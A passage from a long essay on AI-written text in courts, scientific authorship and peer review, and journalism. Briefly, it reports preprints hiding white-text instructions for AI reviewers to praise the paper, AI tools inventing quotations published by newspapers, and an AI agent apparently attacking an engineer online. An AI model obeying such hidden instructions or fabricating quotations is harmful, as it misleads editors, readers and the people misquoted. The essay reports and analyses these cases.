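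The court seems to have quickly become less distrustful of closed AI systems, which keep a firm's data out of models that anyone can use. Most of the controversy was about applying the restrictions even to these systems. Bell worried that information from one case might remain in such a system and turn up in another case, but was "open to persuasion" and saw no objection if a firm could keep the data separate. The version of the note that took effect two months later allows parties to put an opponent's documents into AI if they meet conditions of this kind.

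English guidance for judges also treats some of its precautions as temporary. According to the passage quoted in the Civil Justice Council's interim report, judges may need to remind lawyers to verify AI research "until the legal profession becomes familiar with these new technologies". This sort of distrust best explains the American declarations on briefs and the duty in New South Wales to verify citations in the text of submissions. Neither requirement will be worth the effort if invented cases become rare enough.

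The reasons for the restrictions on witnesses, by contrast, don't depend on the quality of the AI. At the same briefing, Bell called the human element in the administration of justice "a very, very fundamental consideration", and better software would not address that concern. Even a perfectly accurate AI would not have the guard's first-hand knowledge of what happened. According to Legal Futures, the English working group wanted a declaration by witnesses to ensure that they give evidence in their own words, and improving an AI system would not make its words the witness's.

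Better technology could still reduce courts' need for the guard's testimony. Suppose the guard had worn smart glasses that recorded the whole shift, and an AI system could accurately report when and where smoke first appeared. The judge might then rely mainly on the recording, as judges already do with security footage. But the court would still have to ask the guard to find out what the guard noticed at the time.

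## Authorship and peer review in science

A scientific paper combines kinds of text that courts keep separate, and the same people sign all of it as authors. Suppose a team tests a new asthma inhaler on 200 patients. When its paper reports that a nurse measured each patient's breathing every Monday, readers depend on someone having been there, as a court depends on the night guard having been there to see the smoke. The paper's analysis of the measurements resembles an expert's report, and its case for prescribing the inhaler resembles a skeleton argument.

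Listing authors on a paper gives them credit, which helps scientists get jobs and grants, and tells readers who must answer for a mistake. The authors also vouch that the team did what the paper reports, since no reader can go back and watch the work being done.

### Who counts as an author

Many medical journals follow the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all of the following:

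1. Contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper, or review it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

An author need not have written any of the paper and can instead critically review someone else's draft. People who only edited the language or only raised the money belong in the acknowledgements. A nurse who collected the data could become an author if that was a substantial contribution, and the team should then give the nurse a chance to review the draft. So scientists routinely adopt text that a colleague wrote, and a journal can accept AI-written prose while refusing to list AI as an author.

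### What journals allow AI to do

A few researchers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release. It was the second author of a January 2023 article in *Nurse Education in Practice*, according to Balospe's *AI co-authorship precedents*, and the publisher later issued a correction because ChatGPT did not qualify as an author. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, also announced in January 2023 that AI could not be an author in any of its journals. The Verge reported that the company did not object to scientists using AI to help write papers if they declared it.

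The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position. It argued that AI tools can't take responsibility for a paper and, because they aren't legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

Journals agree that AI cannot be an author, but they differ on which uses of AI authors must declare. ICMJE wants authors to declare even help with writing. Springer Nature's policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempts "AI assisted copy editing". *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and relaxed the ban later that year. It now requires no declaration for using AI to improve the clarity of the language or search the literature, according to Manusights, but authors need an editor's permission for AI-generated images. *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* allows the Royal Society's journals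 to ask authors for their prompts and the AI's output.

In January 2026 ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the duty to declare AI use also applies to editors and reviewers, who should state which tool they used and why. The ban on AI authors remains in place.

arXiv, a website where many scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal, has changed its rules more. In autumn 2025 its computer science section began to require peer review before it would accept review articles and position papers. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, as explaining that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper".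 That is a reasonable inference. Readers can discover an invented reference by looking it up, but it suggests that the authors were also careless with things nobody can look up, such as the nurse's measurements.

Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that its volunteer moderators needed time to adapt. Avasthi (2026) objected that AI-assisted work is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. The objection is fair, since a careful researcher with three good papers must now hold one back. But the limit doesn't depend on whether a person or AI wrote the papers, and arXiv describes it as a stopgap.

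### Whether accountability keeps AI off the byline

The usual argument against AI authors is that an author must be able to answer for the work and an AI can't. It seems right that an AI can't, because nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for a paper. But the requirement itself is harder to defend, because science already has authors who can't answer for their papers.

In 2015, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. Few of them could have defended every part of it. ICMJE partly allows for this by asking authors to know which colleagues are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in those colleagues' integrity. Authors in a large collaboration therefore share accountability, and if they can answer for parts they didn't produce, some of them could answer for an AI's part too. The need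 for accountability means that every paper must have human authors, but it doesn't settle whether an AI could be listed beside them.

Dead authors are a clearer exception. *Black Hole Entropy and Soft Hair* appeared in October 2018, more than six months after Stephen Hawking, one of its four authors, died. He could not approve the final version or answer questions about it. Listing him was still right, because he had earned the credit and the three living authors could answer for the paper.

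This suggests that credit is the better reason for keeping AI off the byline. Leaving Hawking out would have wronged him, but a chatbot has no career or reputation to harm. Listing a chatbot could even do harm by giving the human authors something to blame.

Leaving AI off the byline can also mislead readers. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* describes a physics paper in which GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to conjecture the key formula. A student who had done that would expect to be listed as an author. If the paper had not mentioned the model, readers would have credited the physicists with its conjecture.

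Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, invited papers with an AI system as first author. The conference was an experiment in what AI could do, so it made sense to list first whatever had done most of the work. But people still had to submit the papers, and a short statement of what each person and AI system contributed would have given readers the same information without calling software an author.

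### Patients, calculations and sentences

In *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research* (2023), Andrea Taloni and colleagues asked GPT-4 for data showing that one eye operation was better than another, and it generated matching records for hundreds of imaginary patients. People faked data long before AI, including the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented it for dozens of papers. But AI makes faking data much easier, so it matters more that an identifiable person can say where the data came from.

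The nurse's measurements therefore resemble testimony, except that another team can repeat the trial. Repeating it would be slow and expensive, and would show only whether the inhaler works, not whether the first nurse measured anyone.

If a device recorded each breath automatically, its log would be better evidence than the nurse's memory, and the authors would only have to vouch for how they set it up. Authors who have never seen the data can't vouch for much. ICMJE's January 2026 update also added a section on authors' access to data (ICMJE, 2026).

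Anyone can rerun the analysis if the team publishes its data and code. But medical teams often can't publish patients' records, so readers have to trust the authors about the analysis as well. Rerunning the analysis also doesn't test the team's choices, such as whether to exclude the 12 patients who stopped using the inhaler. If AI made that choice, readers should know, and an author should be able to defend it.

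It matters least whether the authors write the prose themselves, as long as they check that it still means what they intended. Checking takes more work than it might seem, because AI editing can strengthen a claim even when the author asks only for better grammar. For example, it might change "some patients improved" to "patients improved", and a check for grammar alone would miss the change because both are correct.

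ICMJE's rules on declaring AI use reflect these differences. Authors should describe AI used for data collection or analysis in the methods section, where readers look for anything that could affect the result. They should declare help with writing in the acknowledgements, where help from human language editors is also credited.

### Proofs that need no author's word

Mathematical proofs don't rely on patient data, so a reader can in principle check everything, but in practice referees often can't. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" that the proof was correct. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to have a computer check every step.

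Computer-checked proofs have since become much more common. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks each step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day, several independently written checkers accepted it, and two organisations responsible for Lean and its library certified it.

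Alpöge admitted in the note to not yet having mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. This doesn't weaken the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody has to take Alpöge's word for it. A similar admission about the trial from an author of the inhaler paper would alarm readers, because they would have only the authors' word for much of it.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, people still have to judge whether the formal theorem means what its announcement says. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. The committee kept the proof private while checking it, and found the formal theorem "initially a bit too weak" to establish this. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence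 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Fukui, a psychiatrist whose proof about magic squares failed a check in Lean, argues that human review now belongs both before a proof, when someone must decide what the formal statement should be, and after it, when someone must understand why the statement is true. The Yang–Mills committee's experience supports the first point.

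A kernel can check that every step of a proof is correct, but not whether the proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. The committee also concluded that the earlier work behind OpenAI's construction "is not properly credited", and it needed experts who knew that work to notice this.

With AI, even honest authors may not know whom to credit. theHigherGeometer (2026) posted an excerpt from a paper in which a mathematician says that an unfinished draft went online in January 2025 without the mathematician's knowledge. The mathematician understood that 18 months later it had become "a feed of the AI models". If so, a model could reuse the draft's ideas, and whoever typed the prompt would have no reason to cite it. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because only the company knows what went into its model.

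The dispute over credit for work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, depends mostly on personal accounts and dates. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about the equations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working privately with Alpöge on related results for about a year and contacted OpenAI on 3 September. OpenAI says its agents had already started on 1 September, after it heard rumours that someone had solved two famous problems. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge works at Anthropic. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the two sides give different accounts of their private conversations.

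Lean can't settle any of this, though dated drafts and logs of the AI's work might. Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

Credit matters most to people who don't yet have a permanent job. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 files of AI-generated mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, warned that such releases could discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem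 solved in the release has lost the chance to be known for solving it. Universities therefore have good reason to find other ways of judging young mathematicians, but the proofs are no less valuable to everyone else.

*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) assigns credit more carefully. It states that its authors had the main ideas themselves by February 2026, lists talks at which they presented them, and names the seven lemmas and propositions that OpenAI's models proved. Readers can check those seven proofs for themselves, but they have to take the authors' word for who had the ideas. The dated talks are included to corroborate that claim.

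### AI-assisted prose in published papers

To estimate how much scientific text is written with AI's help, researchers have looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became popular after ChatGPT's release. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues concluded in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025) that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and on about 40% in some groups of papers. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025) that the share had reached 22% in computer science by September 2024, compared with at most 9% in mathematics.

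These figures are now more than two years old, and the true shares are probably much higher. The method has also become less useful, since authors can delete "delves" and newer models write differently.

Invented references give a rough idea of how often authors fail to check AI output. According to Universe Magazine, Columbia University researchers searched 2.5 million biomedical papers and found fake citations in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, but one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Even the later figure is below 0.4%, so most authors who use AI evidently check their references or don't let AI write them.

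The best case for AI prose is that it helps scientists who aren't native English speakers. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries. Non-native speakers had papers rejected because of their English about 2.5 times as often as native speakers did. Wealthier scientists have long paid editors to fix their English, and journals never treated an edited paper as less the author's own. A chatbot offers similar help to researchers who can't afford an editor.

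In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more papers once they seemed to have started using AI, with especially large increases among those with Asian names at Asian institutions. They also found that complex, polished writing, once a sign of a better paper, was associated with a lower chance of publication among AI-assisted papers. Editors and reviewers have therefore lost a shortcut for judging quality. It unfairly favoured fluent speakers, but without it they have to spend longer on the science itself.

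Requiring scientists to write without AI would bring the shortcut back and harm those who had done good experiments. It would be better to let them use AI and keep the draft they wrote in their own language, as courts keep the original of a translated witness statement.

### The reviewer's own judgement

Journals normally ask two or three specialists to review a paper before deciding whether to publish it. This practice is newer than many scientists assume, as Fukui notes that *Nature* began requiring it for every paper only in 1973. A reviewer looks for mistakes, which others can confirm once someone has pointed them out. The reviewer also judges whether the work is original and important, and editors choose reviewers partly for that judgement.

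Under the earlier proposal about what a text is for, a reviewer could therefore use AI to find mistakes, but not to decide whether the inhaler trial deserves publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning adopted two policies on AI in reviewing in 2026, and the more permissive one was similar to this proposal. It allowed reviewers to use AI to understand a paper and polish their wording, but not to suggest the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. The stricter policy banned any use of AI in reviewing.

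AJMC's *How Medical Journals Are Grappling With AI in Peer Review* describes a study of 100 leading medical journals, which found that 46 prohibited AI in peer review and 32 allowed limited use, mainly because of concerns about confidentiality. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission, to keep the manuscript confidential and to declare any use of AI. In June 2023, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, banned generative AI from its reviews of grant applications, according to Editage's *The ICMJE recommendations on AI*.

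Confidentiality is a good reason to keep an unpublished paper out of a public chatbot, but not out of a secure system that the journal provides. The publisher Elsevier formerly gave a reason that would apply to any system. It said the technology could not do the "critical thinking and original assessment" a review needs, wording that Unsoed's *Generative AI Policies* repeats. Elsevier has since updated its AI policies, as Zhang (2026) announced in August in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*.

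The old wording is out of date as a claim about finding mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that refereed eleven preprints by OpenAI and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the papers' main conclusions still held. In another case, OSVerify caught an error that invalidated a repaired proof after three reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had found nothing wrong. Case studies can't show how often a system misses errors or raises false alarms, but these show that one AI review may be far more useful than another, so an editor should know which system a reviewer used.

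Reviewers were already using AI when it was less capable than it is now. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimates that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers used AI to save time rather than to get a second opinion. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells AI detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR, as entirely AI-generated. AI researchers probably use these tools more than other scientists do, so neither figure is a reliable guide to peer review in medicine or history.

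AI-assisted reviews can affect which papers are accepted. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues matched similar papers submitted to ICLR. Among those close to the acceptance threshold, an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points, because such reviews tended to give higher scores. Authors can also exploit careless reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI tools to give a positive review. A reviewer who pasted the whole paper into a chatbot might pass on its praise without knowing the instructions were there.

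In the largest trial, reported in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR for feedback from an AI system, but left the judgement to the reviewers. The system read each review and privately suggested improvements, for example where a criticism was vague or the paper already answered it. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews, and the paper acceptance rate did not change significantly. The trial doesn't show that the conference chose better papers, which would be very hard to measure. But authors can do more with a specific criticism, such as "the sample is too small to detect a 5% difference", than with "the experiments are weak".

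Journals also use AI for narrower checks. According to *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026), *Science* has worked with the company DataSeer to check whether authors shared their data and code as the journal's rules require. An editor can confirm the result by following a link, so it makes little difference that software did the first check.

A reviewer who submits a chatbot's opinion as their own misleads the editor about how many people have judged the paper, even if the opinion is excellent. The editor of the inhaler paper may think that three lung specialists consider the trial important when only two have thought about it. If the other two also asked the same chatbot, the editor has only the chatbot's opinion, submitted three times. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence avoided this in its 2026 round by adding a labelled AI review, without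 a score, to the human ones. Its organisers could then use any errors the AI found and still know how many people had recommended each paper.

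## Reporting, quotation and bylines in journalism

A scientific paper has a methods section, but a news story rarely explains how the reporter got its information. Readers have to infer this from the byline and phrases such as "told this newspaper".

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town council has voted to close the swimming pool. The reporter sat in the council chamber and saw a councillor walk out before the vote. A swimmer told the reporter, "All three of mine learned in there. Well, two of them." According to a council document, repairs would cost £2.1 million. Someone turned this material into a 500-word story, and an editor decided to publish it.

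As with testimony, the account of the walkout has to come from someone who saw it, unless the council streamed the meeting and readers can watch it themselves.

The quotation must also be a person's own words, but the swimmer's rather than the reporter's. The Associated Press (AP) tells journalists in its stylebook never to alter a quotation, even to correct minor grammatical errors. American libel law is less strict. In *Masson v New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a journalist who deliberately changes a speaker's words has not knowingly published a falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. That test may be sensible for awarding damages, but it would be a poor standard for a newsroom. "Well, two of them" shows a speaker taking care to be accurate, and a tidier quotation would hide that care.

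If the council has published the document, anyone can look up the £2.1 million figure, so it hardly matters whether AI found it. If an official leaked the document, readers depend on the reporter to tell them what it contains and whether it is genuine.

The prose between the quotations can come from anyone, provided the reporter checks its facts and emphasis. A column or film review is different, because readers want to know what that particular writer thinks.

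Readers have no right to a particular editor's judgement, so the decision to publish differs from a judge's decision, despite the resemblance. The reasons for having a person decide are accountability and the chance that a person will notice something absurd. In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times*'s Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off California from 1925 as if it had just happened, because the US Geological Survey had sent an alert by mistake. An editor in Los Angeles would probably have noticed that there had been no earthquake.

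### What newsrooms allow

Most newsroom policies still bar AI from writing stories, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). One of the strictest, Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy*, bars the science magazine from publishing stories "drafted or edited using AI tools". The BBC's first guidance on generative AI ruled it out for news stories and factual research, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*.

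The *New York Times* has different AI rules for staff and freelancers. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that staff may use AI to summarise articles, brainstorm and write social media posts, but not to draft or significantly revise an article. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that freelancers may not use it even to "clean up" or rephrase their writing. Since AI would produce the same sentences for either group, the difference makes more sense as a matter of supervision. The paper can choose its employees' tools and knows much less about how a freelancer works.

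The AP has considerably relaxed its rules on AI. In 2023 it would not let AI create anything for publication (Fortune, 2023). It later experimented with using AI to translate its stories into Spanish and had a member of its translation staff edit them, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that the latest version allows AI for early research, transcription, translation, summaries, grammar and headlines, but not as a replacement for original reporting, checking sources or editorial judgement. AI can therefore write the entire Spanish text of a story as long as an AP journalist did the reporting and another journalist reviews the result.

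The Guardian publishes significant AI-generated elements only with "clear evidence of a specific benefit", human oversight and a senior editor's permission, Creative Brands reported. It also adds a footnote for readers, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*, an article that discloses at the end that an AI assistant drafted it. When the Guardian first announced its approach, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI writing is proliferating in major media organizations* objected that the promise of human oversight would let the newspaper use AI text whenever it liked. The objection is partly fair, since the Guardian decides what counts as a benefit, but requiring permission at least identifies an editor who can be asked to explain the decision.

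Business Insider goes furthest in letting AI write stories. A staff memo allowed journalists to use AI for first drafts and indicated that the site would generally not tell readers (Darcy, 2025). A few months later, the site began a month-long trial of stories by the "Business Insider AI News Desk", including obituaries of chief executives, politics briefs and lottery results. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller said in TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* that more reporting wouldn't necessarily "add a ton of value" to these stories. The site said in a statement in MediaPost's *'Business Insider' To Publish AI-Created Stories Under Business AI Byline* that human editors remained responsible for them.

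A lottery result could carry an AI byline while an AI-drafted interview carried a journalist's. This is inconsistent if a byline names whoever wrote the words, but reasonable if it names whoever did the reporting. Many readers probably assume the person named did both.

### Quotations that nobody said

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in an online article. Shambaugh pointed out that the story's quotations were invented. Ars retracted it, and the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Futurism confirmed that the site later dismissed the reporter responsible. According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy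 Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter had been working with a fever and said the AI tool was supposed to extract "relevant verbatim source material".

Two months later, the *New York Times*'s Canada bureau chief quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation appeared in print and stayed online until 1 May, when the newspaper replaced it with words from a real speech.

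In both cases the main failure was in the wording, and nobody caught it before publication. The summary of Poilievre's views might have been accurate as indirect speech, but the quotation marks falsely presented it as his exact words.

The *Times*'s ban on AI drafting would not have prevented this mistake, because staff could still use AI to summarise. A newsroom that restricts AI only in drafting protects the part of a story that least needs to be a person's own. Requiring every quotation to match a recording, transcript or document would be a better precaution. An ordinary text search can do most of this checking, and it would have flagged an invented sentence that a reporter believed came from a written source. Interviews without a recording would still depend on the reporter's notes.

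The paper's letter warning freelancers became public soon after the correction, although a staff member had made the error. A spokesperson told the Columbia Journalism Review that the letter was unrelated to recent events.

### A reporter who did not exist

In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that several outlets, including *Wired* and Business Insider, had removed articles by a freelancer called "Margaux Blanchard", who apparently did not exist. *Wired*'s article was about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft, and it quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could trace. The deception was discovered after Jacob Furedi, an editor at another magazine, received a pitch about a former mining town in Colorado and could find no evidence that the town existed.

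*Wired* later said that the article had not gone through its normal fact-checking or a senior editor's review. Two AI-detection tools had also classified it as probably human-written.

The story failed on knowledge because nobody had attended the weddings or interviewed the officiant. It also failed on accountability because there was no one behind the byline to answer questions. The wording was good enough to get past professional editors. A duty to declare AI use would have achieved little, as with the invented cases in *Ayinde*, and phoning one of the people in the story would have been more useful.

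The Mississippi Free Press published a column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on an invoice did not match, according to Press Gazette's tracker of such incidents, quoted in beSpacific's *AI in journalism*. *Wired* had also begun to doubt Blanchard over payment details. Editors would do better to confirm a new writer's identity before commissioning anything. Writers who face danger could still publish under a pseudonym if an editor knew who they were.

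### Rewriting by people who weren't there

Journalists were turning other people's notes into stories long before AI. For much of the twentieth century, reporters on American newspapers telephoned their facts to a rewrite desk, where someone who had stayed in the office wrote the story. Robert McFadden, a rewrite man at the *New York Times*, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1996 for writing and reporting on deadline. If McFadden could write about events he hadn't witnessed, it is hard to see why AI may not write the swimming pool story the same way.

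In February 2026 Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com and *The Plain Dealer* in Ohio, described how some of the newsroom's reporters gather information and leave the first draft to AI. A human "AI rewrite specialist" manages the drafting, editors review the story, and the reporter has the final say. Quinn said this gave reporters about an extra day a week for reporting. A student had withdrawn from consideration for a job there because of the arrangement.

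As Quinn describes it, this arrangement meets the requirements of knowledge and responsibility, because the reporter was there, can check the draft against fresh memories and notes, and must approve it. That is better protection than reporters had when they phoned in a story from a telephone box and the rewrite desk finished it after the call.

The comparison is less convincing when the notes have gaps. McFadden could ask a reporter whether the councillor had left in protest or to catch a train, and an editor would hold him responsible if he guessed. A model can also ask, but it may instead write that the councillor "stormed out". Writing also helps reporters discover what they don't know, since a reporter who starts a sentence about the pool's closure may realise that nobody asked when it will happen.

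The extra day Quinn describes is an editor's estimate, and the randomised trial of AI-drafted police reports found no time savings. The Cleveland newsroom could test its claim by randomly assigning similar stories to the two methods, timing the reporters and counting the errors in each draft. It should also count how often reporters went back to a source, because an accurate story can still leave out something important.

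In June 2025 the BBC announced a trial of a more limited version, in which an AI tool puts stories from local newspapers' council reporters into the BBC's house style and a BBC journalist checks each one. The tool starts with a finished story, so it has fewer gaps to fill than one that works from notes.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose their use of AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

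A later amendment caused some confusion about the date because it gave AI providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the delay did not apply to the other transparency duties, so publishers had to comply from August.

The European Commission (2026) says that an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, for example, needs either a label or proper review. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the text is no longer exempt from labelling. If an editor approves the council article in the morning and the newspaper's website automatically generates a summary of it in the afternoon, the summary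 needs its own review or a label.

Publishers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. In February, the Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists (2026) had complained that a draft's requirements for documenting reviews would interfere with editorial freedom. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the final code lets media companies rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards. This protects editors from supervision by officials but also gives outsiders less evidence that a review took place. A planned study by MJRC (2026) will compare what European newsrooms tell the public about human review with their own accounts of their practices.

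The exemption in Article 50(4) suits the prose of a news story, because an editor can check the text and take responsibility for it, but it does not ensure that the byline is accurate. An editor could verify every fact in an AI-written story and publish it, without a label, under the name of a reporter who had done none of the work. In Britain, the press regulator's rules also focus on the published result. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the Editors' Code applies to everything a member publishes, whatever tools its journalists used.

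### Reviewers under strain

The exemption works only if editors review AI-assisted work carefully, and they are already struggling to do so. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. The Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted work its staff must review because they were getting tired. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who helped develop the European code, doubts how well the exemption will work because it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets". The article also describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 people, in which participants adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made those answers wrong.

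Even a careful editor who reads one story at a time cannot see some errors. A translation tool may render doctors as men and nurses as women, as CNTI (2026) notes in a briefing that covers studies of 97 newsroom policies. The researchers found the policies poorly equipped to deal with such subtle biases. One male doctor in a translated story looks normal, and James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that the pattern shows up in 10,000 texts but not in one. Newsrooms that use AI heavily therefore need to examine large samples of what they publish, much as lawyers sample the documents their software rejected.

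### What labels do to readers' trust

Publishers have a commercial reason to want the exemption, because labels seem to make readers trust a story less even when it is accurate. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false headlines, some written by humans and some by AI, with varying labels. They rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, regardless of whether the headlines were true or AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

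The second experiment suggests why. People assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole thing without supervision. A label on the swimming pool story could therefore mislead readers about how much the reporter had done.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a similar effect with whole articles in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, an experiment with 1,483 Americans. People trusted articles less when they carried an AI label, but did not judge them less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work. Listing an article's sources largely removed the effect.

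Both experiments measured immediate reactions to unfamiliar material, and both are a few years old. They can't show whether readers who see labels every day would get used to them, or whether a newspaper would lose more trust if readers later discovered unlabelled AI text than if it had labelled the text. The second possibility is a serious objection to leaving AI text unlabelled whenever the law allows it.

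Surveys suggest that people care both whether and how AI was used to make news. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon and colleagues surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. They found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human. More than half accepted AI for correcting spelling and grammar or for translation, but only 30% accepted it for rewriting an article for different readers and 19% for creating an artificial presenter or author.

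People's comfort with a use of AI is an imperfect guide to its risks. Most respondents accepted translation, although it can change what a source said. Most would have minded an artificial author at least as much as a fabricated quotation, had they been asked to compare them. Only a third thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. A newspaper that does check could use a more precise label than "AI-generated". Under the pool story it might print, "Our reporter attended the meeting and interviewed the people quoted. AI wrote the first draft from the reporter's notes, and the reporter checked it."

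## Public comments, political speech and collective deliberation

Suppose the council had asked residents for comments before it voted to close the swimming pool. One resident wrote, "Dad can't exercise anywhere else since his stroke. Your estimate includes two new boilers, but one of them is only three years old. Please keep the pool open."

This message supplies information about the father and the boiler. It contains an argument that the £2.1 million estimate may be too high if one boiler is nearly new. It is also evidence that a resident wants the pool to stay open. By sending it, the resident exercises a right to take part in the decision, and people have that right even if they know nothing about boilers and argue badly.

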